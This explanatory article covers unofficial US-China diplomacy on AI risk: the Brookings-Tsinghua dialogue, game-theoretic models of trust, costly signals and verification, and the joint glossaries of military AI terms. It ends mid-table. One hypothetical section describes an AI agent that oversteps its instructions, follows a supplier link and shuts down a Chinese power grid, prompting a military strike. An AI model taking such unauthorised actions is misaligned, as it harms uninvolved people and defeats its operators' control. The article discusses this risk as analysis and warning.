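# Unofficial diplomacy on AI safety between the United States and China

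## What unofficial diplomacy is and why the two countries use it for AI

In unofficial diplomacy, people who do not speak for their governments discuss relations between states. Scientists, scholars, retired generals and former diplomats meet in private, often with the same people for years, to talk about problems that their governments cannot or will not yet negotiate. Afterwards they brief officials at home. Americans and Chinese have met this way for decades, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to climate change. Since 2019 they have also met to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI).

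For most of that time the two governments said little to each other on the subject. Their officials held one round of dedicated talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. In 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping restarted the official dialogue and agreed on a communication line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Participants and sceptics disagree about whether the unofficial talks made such agreements possible or merely preceded them.

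### Three kinds of talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, a handbook from the United States Institute of Peace, describes these as formal discussions, typically among high-level political and military leaders, about ceasefires, treaties and other agreements. A recent example is the dialogue on AI that Trump and Xi set up in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced it as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the China-US AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two official texts side by side.

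Track II means unofficial talks between people who hold no government post. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase in 1981. Participants usually know their governments' positions, but nobody expects them to defend those positions, according to a United States Institute of Peace guide to the different tracks. The longest-running example on AI is the dialogue on national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. Other Track II talks address AI as part of discussions about trade. Former officials, academics and people from industry met off the record in Beijing in October 2025 to discuss the digital economy, including semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

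Track 1.5 dialogues fall between the two. They are unofficial talks that some serving officials attend in a private capacity. One such dialogue met for the third time in Beijing in August 2026. It brought together people from Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, and Americans from the Asia Society and elsewhere. The agenda included AI, trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). An official at such a meeting can go beyond the government's talking points, try out an idea, and take the reaction back to the ministry. The tracks are not always distinct in practice, because a professor with no government post may still speak under something close to instructions.

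In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, former US official R. David Edelman gave two reasons why governments care what private citizens say to each other. Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, said governments keep "total deniability", so they can pick up an idea or walk away from it. He added that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies of each detail, so they depend on outsiders to do that work.

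Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, described how this works in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Direct talks between the two militaries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials used Track II meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics, then took the results into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks in 2023. Specialists call it "transfer" when an idea moves from an unofficial dialogue into government policy. Transfer depends on governments that want to listen. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in economic dialogues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told NPR that Track II talks can gain time and prepare the ground but cannot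 make up for a lack of leadership.

### Why the two governments find AI hard to discuss

Both governments expect military and economic advantages from AI, and neither wants to give any up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has presented much of the administration's policy on the AI talks, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two months earlier, Trump had agreed to the incident line but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident line poses almost no risk to the leading country's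 position, while a limit on development might end its lead.

Developers need very large numbers of advanced chips to train frontier models, the most capable general AI models, and the United States restricts the sale of these chips to China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the controls exist explicitly to protect an American advantage in AI. The US Commerce Department tightened them again in November 2026, in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

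Chinese negotiators can hardly discuss AI without raising the chip controls, and American negotiators do not want to bargain over them. When Bessent proposed the incident line to Chinese officials in New York in September, the two sides left the controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out may have been necessary for any progress. A contributor to China-US Focus, an online magazine on relations between the two countries, argued that official dialogue otherwise tends to stall on restrictions and sanctions before it reaches the shared risks.

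Each side also suspects that the other talks about safety in order to slow its rival down. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. When American AI companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow the most advanced development, the idea was poorly received in China. A likely reason is that a freeze would preserve the current ranking, and Chinese participants in the unofficial talks describe their country as the underdog.

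The US administration has accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that some policymakers in Washington also object that the United States has to make concessions to China merely to hold a dialogue. Beran saw the fear of "being held back" on both sides.

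Private companies add a difficulty that nuclear diplomats did not face. No state has a monopoly on AI, as Edelman pointed out, because companies developed it with much help from universities. A government that signs an agreement must therefore bind firms whose work its officials may not fully know about. The companies also have secrets to protect, and may hesitate to send staff to an unofficial meeting in case they reveal them.

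Guest and Williams warn that the meetings could do harm by spreading knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems or by disclosing what a country can already do. Even sharing safety research can be risky, because some of it also makes models more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes the model easier to steer and therefore more useful to an army or a company. Guest and Williams propose choosing topics that would reveal little sensitive information, such as how to carry out a risk assessment before release, or which red lines (capabilities or behaviours that no AI system should have or show) the parties could accept.

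### The dangers they share

Three dangers come up again and again in both countries, and neither government can remove them alone.

- AI in nuclear command and early warning. Early-warning systems gather data from radars and satellites to detect a missile launch, and leaders may have only minutes to decide what the data mean. AI could sort the signals faster. It could also report a launch that never happened, or press a frightened leader towards a decision.
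- Misuse by non-state actors. Terrorists or criminals could use AI to attack power stations and hospitals through their computers, or to develop biological weapons.
- Loss of human control. An AI system might act against the intentions of the people who run it, in ways that they fail to notice or cannot stop.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement leaves a lot unsettled, since a human could make that decision while relying on a machine's account of what is happening. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead. His view appears in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a survey of Chinese views by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that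 works on AI safety.

Misuse by non-state actors is probably the easiest of the three to discuss, because neither government gains if a terrorist group acquires a pathogen. Bessent said in May 2026 that the coming talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, and Edelman has also heard worries about AI and biology from Chinese participants.

Heads of state now talk about the risk of losing control of AI, which once sounded remote to many officials. In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026). Chinese and Western scientists had already signed joint statements about extreme risks of this kind.

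The two sides' concerns overlap less than the list suggests. NPR found that the American side concentrates on cyber weaknesses and losing control of AI, while the Chinese side thinks more about political stability at home and making its own hardware. The two governments can therefore both talk about "AI safety" but want different things from a meeting.

### A malfunction mistaken for an attack

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has warned that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other.

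Suppose an American company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to search the company's networks for weak points. The agent goes beyond its instructions, follows a supplier's connection to China and starts switching off equipment in a coastal province's power grid. The American and Chinese navies happen to be exercising near Taiwan that week. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American addresses but cannot tell whether it is a runaway program or the start of a war. The company may not yet know what its agent has done. Chinese commanders fear that their radars will lose power next, so they order a strike against American military networks. American officers, who know of no attack by their own side, see the strike as unprovoked.

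A message from Washington in the first hour might stop all this. But a government that really had launched an attack would have reason to send the same message, so it would help only if officials in Beijing believed it.

This kind of fear comes from what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. A state that feels unsafe arms itself. Its neighbour can see its weapons but not its intentions, so the neighbour arms too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up spending more and feeling less safe, even if neither wanted a fight. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sees the same pattern in AI, where the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the more insecure both may become unless they adopt shared guardrails.

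The chip controls illustrate the loop. The United States restricts sales partly to limit China's military AI, and Chinese firms respond by building their own supply. Bessent has remarked that Chinese customers now order few H200s, the most advanced chips China may buy, though he also says China's own chip industry is many years behind. If Chinese firms catch up, the United States will have less leverage over its rival than before.

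Talking does not always ease a race between rivals. An exaggerated idea of a rival's progress may well speed up a race, and conversation can correct it, but it can also reveal that the rival is close behind. Guest and Williams cite two formal models of an AI race. In the older one, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, but in the newer one it does so only where a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

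### Does trust have to come first?

Much of the case for unofficial diplomacy rests on the claim that the two sides must build trust before they can reach substantive agreement. Trust here means one side's estimate of how likely the other is to keep an agreement when it could gain by cheating. Substantive agreements limit what a country may build or do, and a country that keeps one loses if the other breaks it. On this view, trust grows through years of contact and through confidence-building measures. These are modest steps, such as giving notice of an incident, that reduce fear without limiting what anyone may build. USIP lists trust among the main things private dialogue can offer. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, participants in the dialogue with Tsinghua explained that they had worked discreetly in part so that the two governments could "gain confidence"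 in dealing with each other directly.

Edelman, who attended the same meetings, says instead that the dialogue has lasted because of mutual interest, not mutual trust. If neither side gains from cheating, the other's honesty hardly matters. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The Americans did not have to trust the Soviet government, because it had its own interest in securing its weapons. The argument is weaker where interests only partly overlap, as they do over limits on frontier models. A country might share the danger and still gain from secretly exceeding the limits.

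A third group cares most about verification, meaning ways of checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. A country that can detect cheating early enough to respond needs much less trust. One writer in China-US Focus doubted that even parallel statements by the two governments would achieve much, since neither could verify or enforce them. The writer also doubted the value of an incident hotline, because earlier crisis lines between the two countries had worked so badly, but still expected the most productive talks on military AI to take place in Track II. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together. But inspection can expose secrets that each side wants to keep, and a country may need some trust before it lets inspectors in.

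The agreements of 2026 do not settle whether trust has to come first. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident line within weeks of new accusations of theft and threats of sanctions, which is evidence against a strict version of that claim. But the line restricts nothing, so people who believe trust comes first can see it as the kind of small step that should precede a real limit. The United States and China have no verified limit on AI that could be used to test the claim.

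### Timeline, 2019 to November 2026

- 2019: American and Chinese experts begin the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security.
- October 2023: Chinese and Western scientists hold the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.
- November 2023: Biden and Xi endorse an official dialogue on AI.
- May 2024: Officials of the two governments meet in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI.
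- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to resume official talks on AI.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Washington on a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel, as both governments confirm in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- November 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement; neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

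## How talking can build trust, and how much trust an agreement needs

Whether trust has to come before agreement depends partly on how much trust the agreement requires. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a simple way to estimate how much is needed. The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied it to rival states in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a government usually has to act without knowing whether its rival wants to dominate it or only to be safe.

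### The assurance game

In an assurance game, each of two players would rather cooperate than compete, but only if the other cooperates too. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) traces the idea to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In his example, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts that the other will help settles for the hare.

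Suppose two countries must each choose between racing to build a dangerous kind of AI and holding back. The table gives the payoffs for a country that sincerely prefers mutual restraint. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

A trustworthy country, in the sense used here, values the agreement (4) more than the lead (3) it could win by cheating on a partner that holds back. An untrustworthy country values the lead more than the agreement, say at 5, so it races whatever the other side does.

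Neither country knows whether the other is trustworthy. Let p be the probability that the other side is trustworthy, and assume that a trustworthy side will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. A country that puts the probability at 60% will race, even though it wants peace and thinks its rival probably does too.

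Both countries have to reach the threshold. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if everyone knows one country to be trustworthy, but that country distrusts the other, both will race. The trustworthy country races out of suspicion, and the other races because it expects this. Even high trust on both sides does not guarantee restraint. If each country expects the other to race, for whatever reason, its best response is to race too, so two peaceful countries can keep racing. They need a way to switch to restraint together, which a meeting or a joint announcement might provide.

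The threshold rises with the harm of being cheated and falls with the advantage of mutual restraint over racing alone. Here the harm is 2, the difference in payoff between racing together and holding back alone, and the advantage is 1. The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the two, or 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3.

Much of the disagreement about trust and AI is about these payoffs. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would risk war and loss of control even for the winner, so rivals need only limited trust to stay out of it. Their illustrative table puts mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at 1. If racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0, as their argument requires, the threshold drops to 1/9.

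The same paper gives a contrasting example, in which an American government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. The government also believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally ruinous. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would do the same. Anyone who thinks that coming second means ruin needs a great deal of trust to hold back, even if they accept that the race is dangerous.

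### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose a country starts with trust of 0.5, below the 2/3 it needs, and the rival government declares that it doesn't want to race. An untrustworthy government would say the same, since it loses nothing by saying so and might persuade the other side not to race. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows why the declaration does not build trust. Trust after a signal equals the probability that the sender is trustworthy and would send it, divided by the total probability of receiving it from either kind of sender. If trust starts at 0.5 and 90% of each kind would make the declaration, trust afterwards is still (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5.

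Now suppose the rival opens a large data centre to foreign inspectors, which 90% of trustworthy governments would do but only 30% of untrustworthy ones. Trust rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Holding back now yields an average of 3 and racing 2.75, so holding back has become the better choice. If the rival refused instead, trust would fall to 0.125, because only 10% of trustworthy governments would refuse, against 70% of untrustworthy ones.

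A costly signal has to hurt a would-be cheater more than an honest sender, but it need not hurt the honest sender much. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. The first step must put enough at stake that a cheater won't cooperate just to wait for a bigger prize, but not so much that even a peaceful state won't dare to go first. Kydd concluded that such a step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

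Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. Each player learned whether their own payoffs were benign or hostile, but knew only the odds that their partner's were benign. The pairs played an opening round, saw each other's choices and then played again. The opening stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the later stakes.

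The mechanism worked in the experiment. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of cooperative opening moves came from benign players, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was benign. At the highest stakes the share was nearly 85%, but many benign players were too afraid to cooperate at all. Benign pairs cooperated most at middling stakes, though still much less than the theory predicts. The starting level of trust also mattered a great deal. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, so the shortfall is harder to dismiss. It gives some support to people who want to build trust before a negotiation starts.

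AI may make costly signals less effective. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending money on a gesture would not convince them, because an aggressive government would spend it too. It would have even more reason than a restrained one to keep its rivals calm until it was strong enough. In the example above, the 30% would rise to 90% and trust would stay at 0.5. A public promise puts a government's reputation at risk, but a country that dominated all the others might no longer care about that. Patell and Guest find more promise in a deposit that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word, though the deposit would have to outweigh the enormous gain from doing so.

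Intentions can also change. A signal from one administration may be weak evidence of how the next will behave, or of how the same people would behave with far more power. Patell and Guest add that the task gets easier if rivals doubt that AI could bring such dominance, because a small increase in their confidence might be enough to prevent a war.

They see several uses for diplomacy, including Track II, even though they class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk. What people say consistently over many years is some evidence, though weak, of what they want. Regular contact also lets a government find out whether the other side believes its signals, and gives the two sides a place to negotiate signals that are harder to fake.

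Talking can sometimes prevent an arms race. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modelled a world in which nearly every government would rather not arm, but a few always will. Fear of those few makes the most nervous governments arm, which frightens others into arming, until every government does. If governments can exchange messages first, the probability of an arms race can fall from certainty to almost zero. The messages carry information because governments that mainly want the rival to disarm speak softly, while those that mainly want to match the rival will speak harshly to find out what it will do. The result depends on governments that always arm being rare, and talk achieves nothing between two governments of that kind.

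Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state's friendly public story is some evidence of friendly intentions. A hostile state that kept up the same story would have to hide what it was really doing, and hiding it would be a burden.

Contact can also correct mistakes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky extend the game over many rounds, in which a country sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. If both sides know when a mistake has happened, two peaceful countries eventually learn to trust each other. If only the country that made the mistake sees the false signal, the other cannot tell why its rival has turned hostile, and the two can end up in permanent conflict. A participant in an unofficial dialogue who says "we took your exercise as a threat" tells the other side how its act was read.

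### What verification changes

Verification can make restraint worthwhile without making anyone more trustworthy. If a country can detect cheating early, it can resume its own programme before it falls far behind. Suppose this raises the payoff of being cheated from 0 to 1. The expected payoff of holding back is now 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, while that of racing is still p + 2. The threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2, so a country with trust of 0.5 now does as well by holding back as by racing. Verification may also deter cheating. If the near-certainty of being caught cuts the value of cheating from 5 to below 4, even an untrustworthy government will keep the agreement, as long as it expects the other side to do so.

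Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance often see enough to threaten the host's security. In the example, if inspection reveals secrets and this lowers the value of mutual restraint by half a point for each side, to 3.5, the threshold rises back to 2/3.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, says rivals need only a minimum level of trust before an agreement, "sufficient to agree to a mutual verification regime". It suggests building this trust by exchanging information, such as the locations of major data centres. The American and Chinese governments would need only enough trust to begin checking each other, and the checks would then provide much of the remaining assurance.

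### Four accounts of how contact builds trust

The model shows the effects of trust but doesn't explain where trust comes from. Social scientists have proposed several explanations, which differ on whose trust is needed.

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that governments act first and talk afterwards, an approach he called "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction", or GRIT. A government announces a small concession and carries it out without waiting for a bargain. If the rival responds in kind, the government takes a larger step. If not, it can reverse the concession. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the arms-control scholar Matthew Bunn explains that each step must be small enough to reverse safely but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

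Taking turns helps in the assurance game as well. If the first country to move races, its rival will race too, and the first country's payoff is 2. If it holds back, and a trustworthy rival would see this and do the same, its expected payoff is 4p, where p is the probability that the rival is trustworthy. The first mover therefore needs trust of only 1/2, instead of the 2/3 needed when both move at once. This advantage disappears if the rival is likely to misread the move. Unofficial contacts can help by explaining what a concession means and what response would count as returning it.

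GRIT has the best experimental support of the four. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), groups and individuals played 30 rounds of a game that rewards cheating against one of four programmed strategies, and GRIT drew more cooperation than the other three. The historical evidence is mixed. According to Russia Matters, a website on relations with Russia, President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 quickly led to a treaty and to other matching steps, which neither side verified. But Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff analysed superpower relations in the 1980s statistically and credited the improvement largely to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. They also found that hostile behaviour overrode the effect of unilateral Soviet gestures. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reviewed three unilateral initiatives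 and cautioned against generalising from so few.

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman used meetings between people rather than concessions. In his problem-solving workshops, a few unofficial but well-connected members of each side meet in private, usually at a university, with impartial social scientists as guides. *The Problem-Solving Workshop* (Kelman and Cohen, 1976) explains that academic norms help participants set aside the habits of the conflict and analyse a specific problem together instead of trying to win arguments. Participants should leave with a more accurate picture of what the other side fears and with ideas that negotiators can use.

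Kelman and colleagues held such workshops for Israelis and Palestinians for more than twenty years, and supporters credit them with helping to prepare the Oslo agreement of 1993. That claim is hard to test. *Mediation and the Transformation of the Israeli–Palestinian Conflict* (Kriesberg, 2001) describes many kinds of mediators who contributed at different stages, so the agreement can't be credited to any one workshop or channel alone. *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (Rouhana, 2000) discusses the difficulty of evaluating the method. People who agree to attend may already be more conciliatory than their compatriots, and researchers can't observe how the same conflict would have gone without the workshops. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is private and has academic hosts, like Kelman's workshops, but the two institutions lead it themselves, without an impartial third party.

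The political scientist Peter Haas placed more weight on shared knowledge than on changed attitudes. In 1992 he described "epistemic communities", networks of experts who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should aim for. Governments facing a technical problem turn to these experts for advice. If the experts in several countries agree, their governments may come to define their interests in similar ways, without necessarily trusting each other more.

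Haas's main evidence came from the Mediterranean, where marine scientists and ecologists gained influence in several governments in the 1970s and 1980s. Those governments became some of the strongest supporters of joint pollution control. But pollution experts rarely have to worry that their advice will help a rival's military. Governments may also simply listen to the experts whose conclusions suit them.

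In the assurance game, such experts would change the payoffs. If they convinced both governments that every outcome involving a race was one point worse than they had thought, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. If the danger turned out to be great enough, even an untrustworthy government would have no reason to cheat. Chinese and Western scientists who sign joint statements about extreme AI risks are attempting something like this.

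Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that trust can grow between two individuals. Leaders who meet face to face may come to see each other as human beings with legitimate fears, and then interpret ambiguous moves more generously. A costly signal works better on someone who is ready to believe it. Wheeler's evidence comes from detailed case studies, including Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the prime ministers of India and Pakistan in 1999. It is hard to separate cause from effect in such studies, because leaders who already want an agreement may also find it easier to like each other.

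### When shared interest is enough

R. David Edelman attributes the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue to mutual interest rather than trust. He said in the Brookings podcast that the U.S. and Chinese governments do not trust each other on AI or many other issues. He says they talk because a conflict neither intended would hurt both.

In the assurance game, shared interest is enough without any trust if a side that holds back is no worse off than if it had raced when the other side cheats. If the payoff for holding back alone rises from 0 to 2, the same as for racing together, the level of trust needed falls to zero. American help with Soviet nuclear safety devices meets this condition, and an unofficial dialogue comes close, since a government can disown the results. Edelman is probably right about the talks themselves, and the same argument applies to other steps that leave a country no worse off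 if its rival does nothing in return.

Limits on frontier models are different, because the cheated side could fall behind. Mutual interest could still produce an agreement if both sides preferred mutual restraint to a secret lead. But each would have to know that the other has this preference, and Kydd's model defines trust as that knowledge. Without it, two governments that both want restraint can still race. The disagreement with Edelman is therefore narrower than it looks. Evidence about a rival's interests can replace faith in its good character, but someone still has to supply that evidence.

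Even a hotline for AI incidents may need more than shared interest, because the receiver has little reason to believe a warning that an attacker would also send. The warning would be more credible if the sender also did something an attacker would avoid, such as shutting down the AI system involved or handing over its technical records.

People who have met for years may trust each other, but the p in the model is one government's estimate of another. In February 1999 India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore and formed a warm relationship with his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. Within months the Indian army discovered that Pakistani troops had crossed into the Kargil district of Kashmir, and the two countries fought there until July. How much Sharif knew of the operation remains in dispute. Scholars and retired officials have even less control over what their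 governments do. Their trust in each other can affect relations between their governments only if they know something about their own government's intentions, and if officials on the other side believe what their own country's participants report.

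## How expert dialogues on military AI are organised

The organisers of an unofficial dialogue decide whom to invite, where to meet and what to discuss, and these choices affect how much a government can learn from it. The dialogue on military AI between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is the best-documented example, because its members have described their methods in public.

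### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, Tsinghua held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum in Beijing, where people from Brookings then asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, about starting regular talks. Xiao Qian recalled this in Brookings' public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The first round took place in October 2019.

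Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, told the same audience that people in both capitals were already talking about an arms race. Yet the two countries had almost no channels for discussing AI. Meserole and others hoped norms for military AI could begin between the two leading powers, then spread to other countries, as some norms on nuclear weapons had.

According to Brookings, two private philanthropic organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the meetings. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026) count 14 rounds since October 2019. The teams met online during the pandemic but otherwise meet in third countries, most recently Germany and the United Arab Emirates. Brookings calls the host countries neutral, although Germany is an American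 ally. Munich is convenient because the teams can meet alongside its annual security conference.

According to CISS, more than 30 people attended the 13th round in Dubai in November 2025 (CISS, 2025), and more than 40 attended the meeting in Munich three months later (CISS, 2026). Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, has led the American team. Its other members include Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

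Xiao described a pool of 20 to 30 Chinese experts who hold their own meetings and do not all attend every round. Some are close to the armed forces. The 14-member terminology group included two retired senior colonels and two professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs. They bring knowledge that a civilian scholar would lack, but their military ties make the dialogue less clearly unofficial than the term "Track II" usually implies.

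For the first few years the teams published nothing. Meserole said this eased the pressure on participants, who didn't have to perform for an audience at home. The organisers also left time for dinners and private conversations. By the time the pandemic forced the talks online, the participants already knew each other.

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos explaining how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. If American officers believe their Chinese counterparts don't know how unreliable a system is, they may expect China to deploy it early and feel pressure to do the same. The memos gave each team evidence that the other understood the problem, which in the assurance game is a reason to think the other side is more likely to hold back.

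The dialogue then moved to war games. Schneider began with short hypothetical cases, such as an AI-enabled weapon that fires by accident, and later added disinformation and nuclear use. The cases never identified the weapon as American or Chinese, so participants could discuss an accident without defending their own country. The two teams took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found their choices informative because each team wrote about what it feared most. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side.

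By the spring of 2024 the teams had reached three understandings about substance:

- Weapons that use AI should comply with the laws of war, particularly distinction and proportionality. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality means not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain.
- Such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
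- Humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and bear responsibility for it.

Biden and Xi endorsed something close to the third point that November, though this does not show how much the dialogue contributed. None of the three points is binding, and the word "appropriate" leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

Since then the agenda has moved from weapons towards AI systems in general. In Dubai the teams worked on a way to rank AI risks by severity and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. In Munich in 2026 they discussed biological security and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend.

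Participants have not always agreed on how capable AI will become. At the 2025 webinar, Ryan Hass of Brookings said Chinese participants had been more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas. Xiao replied that Chinese experts disagreed among themselves. Schneider thought leaders' beliefs mattered more than who was right, because a leader who thinks a machine has reached that level may let it make decisions about war.

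Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from people who use them. Xiao believed the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, but said that tension between the governments had limited its progress and that new sanctions made meetings harder. Hass, who has taken part for seven years, said in the Brookings podcast that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing and others brought sudden progress.

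### One list of terms, two glossaries

Participants noticed early on that they used the same words for different things. They decided to write a glossary, encouraged by one on nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers had published in 2022. The result was two glossaries, one American and one Chinese, and the teams did not negotiate common definitions. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, has nonetheless called the result a shared glossary that provides a common framework.

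1. The teams choose the terms. In February 2025, for example, they put forward 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).
2. Each team looks for definitions that its own government has published. The Americans use sources such as the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms. The Chinese use the People's Liberation Army's own dictionary, national technical standards and papers that China has submitted to the United Nations.
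3. If no official definition exists, the team borrows one from scholars or writes its own.
4. The teams compare their definitions and discuss the differences. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined this work in 2023, said the point was "understanding why we define things differently".
5. Each team publishes its own version. The Americans add that none of their definitions is official and that government policy overrides them.

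At the ninth round, in Munich on 18 February 2024, the teams discussed their first six terms: weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, unmanned systems, lethality, human-machine interaction, and "autonomy and automation". The table gives both teams' definitions of autonomous weapons and of two terms they defined in writing later. The American definitions come from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The Chinese ones come from CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and, for loss of control, from CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

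| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapon** | Once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator could override it. | There are two classes. An "unacceptable" weapon is lethal, acts without human control for the whole mission, has no means of being stopped, kills regardless of circumstances or target, and learns in ways that people cannot predict. An "acceptable" one stays under human control and lets people intervene at any time. |
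| **Meaningful human control** | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training on a properly tested weapon. | A human confirms at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike. |
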